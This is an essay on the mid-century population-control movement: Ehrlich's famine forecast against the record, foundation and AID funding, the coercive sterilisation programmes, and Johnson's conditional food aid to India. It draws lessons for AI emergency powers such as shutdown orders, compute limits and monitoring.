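# Population control and AI emergency powers: how expert alarm led to coercion, and which safeguards the record supports

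## The population alarm and today's AI emergency proposals

Between about 1950 and 1980, many demographers, foundation officials, politicians and newspaper readers came to believe that population growth would soon cause famine and disorder. This population alarm shaped policy on several continents. Governments opened clinics and offered contraceptives to people who wanted them. Some also sterilised people against their will, or withheld food and benefits from those who refused. The feared worldwide famine never came, mainly because farmers grew far more food.

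Other experts now warn that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help small groups build weapons of mass destruction. Governments have begun to use or consider emergency powers in response. People can reasonably disagree about how similar the two dangers are, and a failed forecast about food is not evidence that a forecast about AI will fail. But the population programmes have ended, so anyone can compare what the experts predicted with what officials did and what happened.

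### What the experts feared

In 1950 the world had about 2.6 billion people and was adding 48 million a year, a growth rate of a little over 1.8 percent, according to *Population policies, programmes and the environment*. The population passed 3 billion in 1960 and 4 billion in 1974, according to *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* If growth was steady between those years, the world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and was growing by 2.1 percent a year. The United Nations projects 8.3 billion people and 0.83 percent growth for July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

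A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, because the people it adds go on to have children of their own. The best-known warning about this growth was *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), by the Stanford entomologist Paul Ehrlich. He began with the death rate, which medicine and insecticides had cut in poor countries within a few years while births stayed high. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, 22 people in every thousand died in 1945. Spraying with DDT against malarial mosquitoes began the next year, and by 1954 the figure was ten. Roughly 40 percent of people in poor countries were under 15, so a very large generation would soon be old enough to have children. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, power supply and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living.

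The harvests seemed to bear this out. Crop failures in 1965 and 1966 wiped out a decade of gains in developing countries, and in 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich quoted Raymond Ewell, who knew India well and could not see how the country would feed another 200 million people by 1980. These were reasonable grounds for concern. Ehrlich concluded from them that either people would deliberately lower the birth rate, or war, famine and disease would raise the death rate.

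### The forecast and the outcome

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Because the forecast includes a number and a decade, it is unusually easy to check.

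The famines of the 1970s killed about 3 million people, based on the middle estimates in Our World in Data's catalogue *Famines* (2013); the highest estimates total about 5 million. Most of the deaths were in Cambodia and Bangladesh. Cambodia's famine came in 1979, as the Khmer Rouge regime fell. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods set off panic buying and speculation, and prices soared although food per person had not dropped significantly. Neither famine looks much like a case of population outgrowing the food supply. India, the country Ehrlich discussed at greatest length, has one entry in the catalogue for that decade, for a drought in Maharashtra state in 1972–73. One estimate of the excess deaths there is 130,000, but the economist Jean Drèze thinks mortality rose only marginally if at all, largely because the government gave public work to as many as 5 million people.

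Famine counts are rough, and this catalogue omits some crises, such as the one in Bihar, India, in 1966–67, because they lack a reliable death toll. Still, the true toll for the 1970s would have to be more than thirty times the count to reach even 100 million. Famine statistics also leave out deaths from chronic hunger. The highest figure Ehrlich cites for those is 5 million a year, or 50 million over a decade, and they were already happening when he wrote. The world death rate did not jump either. Life expectancy rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and its steepest fall came in 1958–60, during China's great famine.

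The change is larger over a longer period. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers only famines with more than 100,000 deaths, gives about 130 million deaths for 1870–1970 and fewer than 9 million for 1970–2022. Famine has increased somewhat in recent years, and Our World in Data attributes the deadliest modern famines mainly to war and the abuse of political power.

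Lam (2025) found in *The Next 2 Billion* that food output grew faster than population in every region of the world over the past sixty years. Most of the increase came from higher yields per hectare. Ehrlich knew about the new wheat and rice varieties behind the first gains but set them aside as too recent to judge. He also dismissed people who saw hope in falling birth rates, comparing them to someone who takes a slightly milder day in December for the approach of spring. The world's growth rate had peaked in 1963, five years before his book came out, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Women had more than 5 children each on average in the 1960s and have 2.3 now, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). Ehrlich wrote as if he were sure this decline would not happen, though nobody in 1968 could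 have been sure that it would.

Those who raised the alarm were right that growth on this scale was new and that many women wanted contraception and could not get it. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) calls the demographic change of the period unprecedentedly rapid. Ehrlich cites a doctor's account of Colombian mothers who went from ineffective folk methods to backstreet abortion, infanticide and sometimes suicide while trying to have fewer children. Those who raised the alarm were wrong about the date, scale and main cause of famine, which in the worst cases was caused mainly by politics. Their most damaging error may have been to claim that mass death was already certain, since a reader who accepts that will think the harm from almost any countermeasure is small by comparison.

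### How the book was received

The book's title came from a 1954 pamphlet by the Hugh Moore Fund, one of the foundations that promoted the alarm. The public ignored the book at first, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On 9 February 1970, Johnny Carson gave Ehrlich a full hour of *The Tonight Show*. Ehrlich returned more than twenty times, and the book sold over two million copies, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026). He also became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a Washington campaign group, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

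Many of the people best placed to correct Ehrlich did so only in private. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, describe how American demographers criticised this kind of argument at their own meetings. In his 1968 presidential address to their association, Ansley Coale pointed out that a much smaller American population could still ruin its air and water if nobody regulated waste. Merchant and Grace argue that demographers rarely said such things in public because popular fear of population growth brought support for their own plans to lower birth rates, which they defended on economic grounds. That is a judgement about motive, and not every demographer disagreed with Ehrlich. The prominent demographer Kingsley Davis joined the board of Zero Population Growth. If the judgement is sound, expert criticism existed but did not reach the people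 who needed it.

People were still arguing about the book when Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93. The *New York Times* obituary called his forecast "premature", and Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) answered that he had simply been wrong. "Premature" is hard to defend, because it implies that food supply has been growing more slowly than population, when for sixty years it has been growing faster. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then to shrink slightly.

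### From family planning to force

Ehrlich hoped that "incentives and penalties" would be enough to control population in the United States, but wanted it done "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He discussed adding sterilants to the general supply, with the government rationing the antidote, but dropped the idea because the science was not ready, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pointed out. The most famous book of the population alarm thus already contained the step from warning to compulsion. Actual programmes varied more widely, and four kinds of practice need separate names.

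- **Voluntary family planning** helps people to have the number of children they want. A clinic practises it when it offers a woman a choice of methods and removes her intrauterine device (IUD), a small contraceptive placed in the womb, whenever she asks.
- **Incentive payments** are money or goods for a person who agrees to sterilisation, or for whoever recruits that person. Indian states in the 1960s paid men who had vasectomies and also paid the recruiters who brought them in.
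- **Pressure** works through threats, or through withholding something. Bunk's *Worried About a Population Bust?* describes Native American women who faced the loss of their children or their welfare benefits if they refused sterilisation, and women in India who had to accept an IUD to obtain food.
- **Force** dispenses with consent. Many of the sterilisations in India during the Emergency of 1975–77, when the government had suspended civil liberties, were of this kind. So was the refusal of some Indian clinics to take out an IUD that a woman no longer wanted.

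Coercion means obtaining compliance by force, by threat, or by withholding something a person needs or is entitled to. Pressure and force both fit that definition, and voluntary family planning does not. Incentive payments are harder to classify because a family with enough to eat can decline the offer, while a family without food may find it very hard to distinguish from a threat.

One government can also put pressure on another. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India on condition that it speed up its family planning campaign, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. Some writers went further and proposed aid triage, refusing aid to countries judged beyond saving so that others could receive more.

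### What an emergency power is

An emergency power is legal authority to act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. Ordinary regulation is deliberately slow. A legislature or agency publishes a general rule, the people it will burden can object, and the rule takes effect on a date announced in advance. An official using an emergency power acts first, often against one person or firm, and those affected can object afterward. Food law commonly includes both hygiene rules for all restaurants and emergency authority to close a single dangerous kitchen immediately.

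The trigger for such a power is the event or finding required before an official may use it. A sunset clause ends the power, or an order made under it, on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

A famine declaration has a measurable trigger, although it prompts aid and confers no power to compel anyone. According to Our World in Data, at least one household in five must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of people must be acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Parts of South Sudan met these criteria in February 2017. Aid arrived, and by May no area still met them, but over the same months the share of the whole country in a food crisis or worse rose from 32 to 45 percent. A strict trigger can therefore cease to be met while the wider danger grows, and because this one counts deaths, it is also met late. Using a forecast like Ehrlich's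 as the trigger would have allowed early action, but nothing that anyone could observe in 1968 would have shown the condition to be absent.

Delay and disbelief also cause harm. China's famine of 1959–61 killed an estimated 15 to 33 million people, while the Chinese authorities and some Western observers insisted that the country had averted famine.

Governments now use or are considering three kinds of power over AI, each of which can take an ordinary or emergency form. A shutdown order is a government order to withdraw, slow, suspend or switch off an AI model or data centre. Limits on compute restrict the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers may use to train and run AI models. Monitoring lets officials or companies see what developers are building and what users are doing with it, so they can find a danger before it does harm.

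Any of the three could prevent a disaster if a warning is sound, but could also do serious damage if the warning is mistaken or an official abuses the power. What safeguards must be in place for a government to act on an expert warning without resorting to coercion?

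## How foundations and forecasters built the consensus

In 1965, when the United States first spent foreign-aid money on population, fewer than 20 developing countries had family planning programmes. By 1976 more than 50 had them, and the United States had supplied about 60 percent of the international money for population work. These figures appear in a 1976 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, but GAO staff took them from documents of the Agency for International Development (AID, later USAID), which had spent the American money. Governments deciding whether to act on the population alarm often had to rely on information from people whose own work depended on the answer.

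### Private donors

John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, tried in the late 1940s to interest his fellow trustees at the Rockefeller Foundation in birth control. They preferred agriculture, which was less controversial at home and abroad. Some of the staff felt obliged to address population growth, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population Related Fields*, because critics had accused the Foundation of curing people only to let them starve. But the trustees put little money into population before 1963, and Rockefeller acted without them. In June 1952 he gathered about thirty scientists and birth control campaigners at Williamsburg, Virginia. That November he founded the Population Council, a private body that paid for research and later advised governments.

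John D. Rockefeller III gave the Population Council $100,000 and soon added $1.25 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council*. The council's first president, Frederick Osborn, was a founding member of the American Eugenics Society, and some early supporters worried as much about who was having children as about how many were born.

The Ford Foundation gave the Population Council $600,000 in 1954 and another $1.4 million later in the decade, but at first its officers paid little attention to population. Harkavy, who ran Ford's population programme from 1963 to 1980, found that two officials later wrote appraisals of the department behind these grants and neither mentioned the subject (*The Population Movement Flourishes*). One of them was Bernard Berelson, who later became the Council's president. Ford soon took the subject more seriously.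 The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Women's Rights in the Population Field* reports that Ford grants made up more than 40 percent of the Council's budget between 1954 and 1968. By 1968 Ford was also spending about $8 million a year on reproductive biology, as much as the federal government, according to The New Republic's *More Studies and More People*.

Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from paper cups, tried to persuade the public instead. His fund published the pamphlet that gave Ehrlich's book its title, and he paid for full-page newspaper advertisements about the population explosion. Private groups also ran the first small clinics in many countries. The World Bank's *Family Planning Programs* (1979) credits them with helping to "de-sensitize populations to the emotional nature of family planning". Carder, a former demographer for the United Nations population fund, and Park call it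 "softening up" in *Bombast in Bucharest* (1975). The Bank approved of this work and Carder and Park did not, but their descriptions of it agree fairly well.

### Governments take over the bill

In 1958 President Eisenhower asked William Draper, a banker and retired general, to chair a committee on military aid. Moore urged Draper to take up population growth, and in 1959 the Draper Committee recommended that the United States help slow it in any country that asked. Eisenhower refused, telling reporters that he could hardly imagine a subject less suited to government. Draper kept lobbying. According to The New Atlantis' *The Population Control Holocaust*, a fierce polemic against the programmes, he later helped persuade President Nixon to back a United Nations population fund.

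Lyndon Johnson was more willing than Eisenhower to fund population work, and AID began spending on it in 1965. The next year AID put Reimert Ravenholt, an epidemiologist, in charge of a new population office, which he ran until 1979. Congress set aside money for the work from 1968. In the table, the figures for the Rockefeller gifts and Ford's grants to the Council come from Philanthropy Roundtable, and the rest come from the GAO. AID's figures are for American fiscal years, and some money is counted twice because AID also paid into the United Nations fund.

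| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| John D. Rockefeller 3rd, to the Population Council | early 1950s | $1.35 million |
| Ford Foundation, to the Population Council | 1950s | $2 million |
| Ford Foundation, all population grants | 1952–74 | $192 million |
| AID | 1965–67 | $10.5 million |
| AID | 1968 | $34.7 million |
| AID | 1970 | $74.6 million |
| AID | 1973 | $125.5 million |
| AID | 1975 | $110 million |
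| United Nations Fund for Population Activities | 1974 | $61.4 million |
| World Bank loans and credits | 1970 to March 1975 | $122.7 million |

AID spent $732 million over the decade to June 1975. About $202 million went to family planning services and $99 million to contraceptives. Another $153 million, a fifth of the total, paid for demographic and economic analysis, policy development and public information. AID ranked the people whose behaviour it needed to change, and policymakers came second, after parents. So the agency was helping to create demand for its own programmes. By 1976 requests from developing countries were about double what donors could pay for, and AID's population office wanted as much as $250 million a year until 1985.

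Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, became president of the World Bank in 1968, and the Bank approved its first population loan, $2 million for clinics and training in Jamaica, in fiscal 1970. According to The New Atlantis, he made loans to poor countries depend on population control, with Bank experts setting yearly sterilisation quotas. The GAO described a narrower condition. A government that wanted a population loan had to state clearly that it wished to slow population growth and had to contribute some of its own money. The auditors mentioned no quotas, but they did not examine how the Bank negotiated its other loans, so their report is only weak evidence against the quota claim.

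### One funder in several roles

Douglas Ensminger ran the Ford Foundation's office in Delhi for nineteen years, until 1970. Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* describes how Ensminger won over India's health ministry. In 1955 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told him that nothing could happen without the health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, a follower of Gandhi who was uneasy about birth control. Ensminger talked to her for an hour about poverty and family size, and let her ask whether he could find her some experts. He already had two consultants ready, and Rockefeller had promised to pay for them himself so that they would not appear to represent either foundation.

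The two were Leona Baumgartner, who ran New York's public health services, and Frank Notestein, a Princeton demographer whose research office the Rockefeller Foundation had supported for years. They helped write Kaur's first policy statement on population and advised her to set up a separate family planning body, which the government did in 1956. Ford made its first large grant to the ministry in 1959, giving $300,000 for training, research, pilot projects, consultants, drugs and equipment. By the mid-1960s Ensminger had 72 foreign professionals and 177 Indian technical and administrative staff, and some of Ford's consultants worked inside the ministry. In 1965 a Population Council staff member reported that several Indians had told him the government did whatever Ford said it should in family planning.

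Ford also judged the results. When sterilisations and IUD insertions began to fall in 1969, Ensminger sent the health minister a consultant's report that recommended better training and more use of incentives. A Ford report the next year considered compulsory sterilisation, along with tax and property rules to enforce smaller families. The report acknowledged that such measures "may seem harsh or punitive" but said the urgency might justify them. In 1971 Ford published its own analysis of India's programme. By then the foundation had paid for research, the advisers who drew on it, part of the programme and reports on the programme's progress. Its staff would have needed unusual detachment to conclude that the problem was smaller than they had thought, or that the programme was doing harm.

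Foreign money strengthened one side of an Indian argument and paid for its staff, but Americans did not impose all this on India. A committee of the Congress party, chaired by Nehru, had called for birth control in 1940, partly from a fear that the lower castes would outbreed the higher ones. India's first five-year plan included population control before Ford had spent anything on it. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* (2021) describes educated Indians writing to newspapers in the early 1970s to complain that the government was doing too little. Ford's board also held Ensminger back, approving $5 million of a proposed $12 million in the early 1960s.

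The people these programmes targeted had much less influence. According to The India Forum, Indian women complained that a contraceptive device broke or made them bleed, but the Population Council's researchers reconsidered it only after women at other test sites, including Chile, South Vietnam and Turkey, reported similar effects. Indian officials decided against promoting a foaming spermicide because they assumed that village women could not learn to use it. Surveys found that working-class couples wanted condoms and IUDs, but planners kept steering them towards sterilisation.

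Evaluation was weak outside India too. In 1976 a Population Council official could not tell the GAO what specific criteria the Council used to judge whether a project had worked. The United Nations fund measured progress by the share of each project's annual budget spent, although its director had set up a section to look at quality. The International Planned Parenthood Federation, which received more AID money than any other private group, evaluated its own projects, while AID's auditors checked its accounts. AID did approve an independent study of the Pathfinder Fund, a charity that got almost 90 percent of its income from AID, and the study team found that the charity had broadly met its objectives.

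Estimates of population growth, the basic measure of success, differed. In the mid-1970s, AID's population office put world growth at as little as 1.6 percent a year, the Census Bureau at 1.7 to 1.9 percent, and the Population Reference Bureau, a private research group, at 1.8 percent. The lowest figure came from the office that wanted credit for the decline, though that could be a coincidence, because the data were poor. In 1977 AID itself commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review fertility in the developing world, because demographers were still unsure what current levels were in some countries and whether they had recently changed. AID deserves some credit for paying for the review, but it came after twelve years of spending. An outside evaluator with separate funding could have begun much earlier. The same applies to research on AI risk, where a few donors pay for much of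 the work.

### What an extra birth was supposed to cost

Family planning clinics had to compete with dams and factories for money, and economists supplied a reason to prefer the clinics. In 1958 the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published a study of India's prospects from 1956 to 1986, comparing a scenario where fertility stayed high with one where it fell by half over 25 years. The workforce was nearly the same in both for the first fifteen years, because everyone who would be working had already been born. But with high fertility there were more children to feed, house and teach, so families saved less, and the government spent more on schools and health clinics and less on factories and irrigation. The lower investment slowed growth. By 1986, projected income per person was about 40 percent higher in the low-fertility scenario.

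This forecast was far milder than Ehrlich's. Nobody starves in the model, and income per person rises whether or not fertility falls. The results also depend heavily on Coale and Hoover's assumption that capital drives output and an extra worker adds nothing to it. That may have been fair for a country with many underemployed farm workers and very few machines, but it meant that a child could not repay the cost of raising it, however long the projection ran.

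Stephen Enke, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military, put a dollar value on preventing a birth. He estimated what a child would consume each year and discounted those amounts, which means reducing each future sum to what it is worth today, because money in hand can earn interest. The total is the consumption that preventing the birth "releases" for other people. In a country with an income of $100 a head, Enke put this at $280 with a discount rate of 15 percent and $384 with a rate of 10 percent. He counted only the first fifteen years, in which a child produces very little, and remarked that few heads of government look further ahead than that.

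An example with invented figures shows how much those two choices matter. Suppose a person consumes 100 a year for 60 years and produces 200 a year from age 15 to 60, for lifetime totals of 6,000 consumed and 9,000 produced. With discounting, the costs of childhood count nearly in full because they come early, but the later output counts for much less. The 200 produced in the sixteenth year is worth 125 at birth at a discount rate of 3 percent, and only 21 at 15 percent.

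| Discount rate | Net value at birth, whole life | Net value at birth, first 15 years only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | −503 | −585 |
| 5 percent | −183 | −1,038 |
| 3 percent | +380 | −1,194 |

The same person counts as a loss at a discount rate of 5 percent and a gain at 3 percent, with the turning point just above 4. If the calculation stops at age 15, every birth is a loss at every rate, and a lower rate makes the loss look larger. Enke used high rates because capital was scarce in poor countries, and a dollar invested there might earn 15 percent. That is a sensible way to compare a clinic with a dam, but a much worse way to decide whether a country is better off with another person in it, because the calculation includes nothing for the parents who wanted the child or for the child's own life.

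The argument reached the White House in the spring of 1965. Robert Komer, an aide on the National Security Council, summarised it for the President, and the covering note to his *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff* called it a "little flank attack" that might get through Johnson's defences. Komer told a colleague to read Enke's paper but had not wanted to overload the President with it, so Johnson seems to have received the conclusion without the assumptions behind it. On 25 June, at the United Nations' twentieth anniversary in San Francisco, Johnson said in a speech that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred invested in economic growth.

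No surviving calculation ties that ratio to Enke's paper, though the timing and form of the claim make a link likely. With Enke's figure of $280, and assuming ordinary investment just earns back its cost, a ratio of twenty to one requires a programme that can prevent a birth for $14. Enke stated his assumptions and the arithmetic follows from them, so The New Atlantis goes too far in calling the study fraudulent. The failure came later, when a president presented a result that held for one discount rate and a fifteen-year horizon as a general fact in a speech.

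Enke came to expect measures beyond clinics. He wrote to a newspaper columnist that financial bonuses and penalties for parents were "ultimately inevitable", and enclosed two of his papers, one of which came from an AID project.

### Beyond family planning

Some of the sharpest criticism of the programmes came from people who thought them too weak. In 1967 Kingsley Davis argued in *Science* that family planning lets couples have the number of children they want, and that in most poor countries couples wanted so many that the population would keep growing quickly even if clinics satisfied everyone who came to them. He noted that South Korea's much-admired programme left women who wanted more children out of its target group.

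If Davis was right, a government that insisted on stopping growth could either change what people wanted, through schooling, jobs for women and security in old age, or override their wishes. The Rockefeller Archive Center treats his article as an early step towards a broader and less medical approach. But his argument also helped those who favoured compulsion, and Davis, a board member of Zero Population Growth, was himself worried about population growth.

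Bernard Berelson, then president of the Population Council, took up the challenge in 1969 in a review called "Beyond Family Planning", which collected 29 of other people's proposals. They ranged from better maternity care to a temporary sterilant in the water supply, and included payments for not having children, licences to have a child that parents could buy and sell, and making food aid depend on population control. He judged each proposal by six criteria: whether the technology existed, whether politicians could accept it, whether officials could run it, whether the country could afford it, whether it was ethically acceptable, and whether it would work.

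On the ethical criterion, Berelson asked how much of its values a society should be willing to give up to solve a great social problem. He rated compulsory measures poorly on ethics and on political and administrative feasibility, although he thought they would work if anyone could impose them. He preferred to extend voluntary services first. The review was careful and humane, and it probably discouraged some bad ideas. Its weakness was that ethics was only one of six criteria, so a reader who had accepted Ehrlich's forecast could decide that preventing mass death justified compulsion. Ford's India office was considering compulsory sterilisation a year later.

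### The critics from outside

Other critics questioned whether the people running the programmes understood those they were meant to help. In 1953 the Rockefeller Foundation began funding a Harvard study in villages near Khanna, a market town in the Punjab. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes the aim as introducing contraception and measuring its effect on births, health and the local economy. Many villagers accepted contraceptive tablets, but the birth rate fell no faster than in comparison villages where nobody had offered the tablets.

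The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani went back to one of the villages and published *The Myth of Population Control* in 1972. Farmers told him that they had accepted the tablets to be polite but had not used them. They needed sons to work the land and to support them in old age, so for them a small family meant poverty. Science for the People's *Not Better Lives, Just Fewer People* cites similar evidence from Pakistan, where a 1968 survey found that a woman needed about five children to be reasonably confident that her husband would have a surviving son later in life.

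Mamdani talked to people in one village, and what they told him does not hold for every poor family. The Indian surveys of working-class couples found real demand for contraception. But his findings undermined Enke's assumption, built into his calculations, that poor parents were making an economic mistake. The Harvard team's full account also came late, in 1971, more than a decade after the main trial ended. In the meantime, India had increased its family planning budget more than fivefold.

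In August 1974, governments met in Bucharest for the United Nations World Population Conference. The leading donors had prepared for it the year before at Bellagio, a Rockefeller Foundation villa on Lake Como. Of the two dozen experts who attended, none was a woman and only two came from poorer countries, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. David Bell of the Ford Foundation recorded participants' complaints that foreign help with population was "too simple, too coercive, too narrow". Most participants still expected the Bucharest conference to endorse firm commitments to lower birth rates.

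Delegates instead proposed more than 300 amendments to the draft plan, and a majority rejected an American proposal for smaller families. The final text affirmed that people should decide "in a free, informed and responsible manner" how many children to have, and it treated population as one part of economic development. Karan Singh, India's health minister, said that development was the best contraceptive. Rockefeller surprised the donors most by calling for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of the field he had done much to create. Berelson had drafted a speech for him about birth rates, but Rockefeller gave one that his aide Joan Dunlop had written with Adrienne Germain, a women's health advocate. Berelson left the Council soon afterwards, officially because of his health.

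In the richer countries the criticism had some effect. Rockefeller went against Berelson's advice and chose a new Council president who shared Dunlop's outlook. In July 1976 AID announced a policy that gave more weight to social and economic change, and the GAO applauded it. In India very little changed. Prakash calls Singh's remark empty rhetoric, and in April 1975 the country's family planning council proposed higher payments for sterilisation. Coercion there soon became much worse, and international donors kept supporting the programme in 1975–77.

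### How much agreement there was

Around 1970 most American demographers agreed that the current rate of population growth was undesirable. Preston (1970), in *World Population*, told fisheries scientists that "little disagreement remains" on this point. The next year the National Academy of Sciences published a report, with AID's support, that listed many harms from rapid growth and urged governments to reduce it.

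Despite agreeing on that point, the experts disagreed about much else. Harkavy (1967), in *Impact of Family-Planning Programs on the Birth Rate*, noted that two leading demographers in the same university department held different views of the progress being made. They were Philip Hauser of Chicago, who doubted that the programmes could do much, and his colleague Donald Bogue, who thought that they were about to end the population explosion. Alfred Sauvy, a prominent French demographer, had helped to delay action at the United Nations for years. The experts also had no common position on compulsion, since Berelson's review would have served no purpose if they had.

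By the 1980s the economic case looked weaker. In 1983 Henderson, then a White House economist, told a government colleague that the supposed link between slower population growth and faster economic progress could not be documented because it was not true (*My 1983 Memo on Population Growth*). In 1986 a new National Academy panel that included Preston still concluded that slower population growth would, on balance, help most developing countries. But it thought the effect was modest and depended heavily on a country's markets and institutions, and it found little evidence that population growth reduced saving, a central step in Coale and Hoover's model. The panel supported family planning largely because couples benefited from it.

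The Academy favoured slower population growth in both its 1971 and 1986 reports, but by 1986 it thought the problem was smaller. That change matters for coercion because a modest economic gain can justify opening clinics but cannot justify forcibly sterilising anyone.

Even then, an official could not always say so publicly. In 1994 the World Bank economist Lant Pritchett published an article arguing, much as Davis had, that the number of children people want matters far more than their access to contraceptives. According to Harkavy, his co-author Lawrence Summers had to take his name off it after joining the Clinton administration, because the argument conflicted with the administration's support for family planning abroad.

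## Food aid used as pressure

A poor country could refuse a grant for contraceptives with far less harm than it could refuse wheat during a drought. From the summer of 1965 until 1967, President Johnson released American grain to India a few weeks or months at a time, while his officials pressed for changes in Indian policy. Diplomats called this the short tether. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* presents the wheat as given in exchange for faster family planning. The State Department's published documents support the weaker claim that action on population was one of several American demands, and a minor one in 1965.

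### Wheat for rupees

Congress passed Public Law 480 in 1954, largely to dispose of surplus crops. Title I let poor countries buy American food with their own currency, and Title II covered gifts for disaster relief. India paid in rupees and kept its scarce dollars for other imports. Time reported that in 1956 India agreed to buy farm products worth $592 million for about $306 million. A four-year agreement for wheat and rice worth $1.276 billion followed in May 1960, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. By the mid-1960s the sales came to nearly 30 million tons of grain, or 64 kilos for every person in India, according to an American statement in the files of the LBJ Library (2025).

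Long food aid agreements let Indian officials plan stocks and rations. When the existing agreement expired on 30 June 1965, Johnson did not replace it with another long one. In July he told India's ambassador that Congress must share responsibility for feeding India, and that Indian comments on the Vietnam War had made the aid bill harder to pass (State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1965)).

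India got a sixty-day agreement instead. Chester Bowles, the American ambassador in Delhi, wanted fifteen months. In September he wrote directly to President Johnson because nobody had answered his earlier messages. He reported that rumours of a hold-up were already contributing to hoarding and higher prices (State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House*). Johnson allowed one more month.

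Two of Johnson's advisers, Bundy and Komer (1965), proposed a longer interval in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. They thought quarterly releases would not reduce leverage. Two weeks later McGeorge Bundy had come to accept monthly renewals "with a short rein", and saw no harm in them as long as the supply was not interrupted. In late October Johnson approved another thirty days' supply, or 500,000 tons.

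### The bargain in Rome

By then the monsoon had failed. Lester Brown, a US Department of Agriculture economist working in Delhi that autumn, heard from an oil company manager that diesel sales for irrigation pumps had nearly doubled. Someone at the embassy had also cancelled a duck-hunting holiday because the lake was dry. Brown cabled a warning to Washington, as he recalled in The Globalist's *U.S.-India* (2014). Orville Freeman, the agriculture secretary, had the estimates checked and told Johnson that the harvest would fall by at least 10 million tons from 88 million. That would cut annual grain per person from 174 kilos to 152, as Freeman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Italy to the Department of State*, and even 174 kilos was well below the United Nations' minimum standard.

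Freeman was in Rome to meet India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam. Bundy (1965) reports in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that Freeman had promised to have "a hard talk" with Subramaniam and to offer no specific reward. Brown drafted their agreement in a day, on three double-spaced pages. India would guarantee farmers a minimum price for wheat and rice instead of holding prices down for city dwellers. It would also leave more fertiliser production to private companies and speed up the spread of high-yielding dwarf wheats from Mexico. The United States would send large amounts of food as long as India carried out these reforms. Brown lists no terms about births.

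India's cabinet accepted all but one minor point, and Subramaniam announced the policy to Parliament on 7 December. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Komer)*, Komer now put the shortfall at up to 20 million tons and thought some starvation was inevitable. He advised Johnson to send enough to look generous, "yet limited enough to retain full bargaining leverage". India might need 1.5 million tons a month, but he suggested 750,000, partly because its ports could not handle the full amount.

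Johnson took the danger seriously. On 17 December he gave Freeman the use of the whole government's resources to plan famine relief, and a few days later he told Freeman to follow every sack of wheat from the American silo to the Indian stomach (Handley (1965), in *Memorandum of Conversation*). Some 600 ships carried grain to India in a year, and American officials anchored a supertanker in the Bay of Bengal as an extra port. But Brown, who was proud of the policy, recalled that the ships stopped sailing several times because India had fallen behind on its promises.

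At a White House briefing in March 1966, a reporter asked how India could be short of 17 million tons and get by with 11 million. Freeman answered, "They will just eat less" (American Presidency Project (1966)). He expected some hunger but said the Indians did not expect starvation.

### Bihar

The rains failed again in 1966, most severely in the state of Bihar and neighbouring areas, home to about 100 million people. In late August Bowles recommended sending 2 million tons of food. By 8 November he still had no decision. Bowles (1966) warned in *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that even with immediate approval, fewer ships would arrive by mid-January, when the shortage would be at its worst. He added that doling out food a few months at a time had made it impossible for India to plan.

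Freeman recommended 1.2 million tons. Johnson telephoned him on 10 November and complained that Freeman's memorandum contained "the best damn arguments I ever saw" for refusing, since it listed promises India had not kept (State Department's *Editorial Note*). He wanted someone to check each promise and Congress to share the decision. In December, after two teams from Congress reported, he released 900,000 tons, according to India Before 91 (1966). If Bowles was right about shipping times, that grain could hardly have reached Indian ports before February.

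The Bihar government declared famine in parts of the state in April 1967. Without a reliable count of the dead, nobody can say whether the delay killed people or how many. Only the United States had enough grain to fill a gap on this scale, as Brown recalled in The Globalist, and its wheat almost certainly saved a great many lives. But because India depended on a single supplier, a pause in American shipments could put the same people at risk. Voters in Bihar punished their state government at the election of February 1967, but they had no say over the American government.

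### What Johnson wanted

Farm reform is the best-documented motive, at least at the start. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured Bowles in October 1965 that the short extensions had nothing to do with Kashmir, over which India and Pakistan had just fought, and came only from doubts about India's plans for growing food. The terms agreed in Rome fit that explanation, and so do the American conditions for supplying 3.5 million tons in the first half of 1968. Rostow explained in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the main condition was that India abolish the zones restricting the movement of grain between its states.

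Farm reform does not explain nearly as well why Johnson held back wheat in the autumn of 1966. In October William Gaud, the head of AID, judged India's farm performance "incomparably better than in any previous year", and Bowles reported that foreign experts in Delhi agreed. If Johnson had only been rewarding reform, he would have had good reason to send the wheat.

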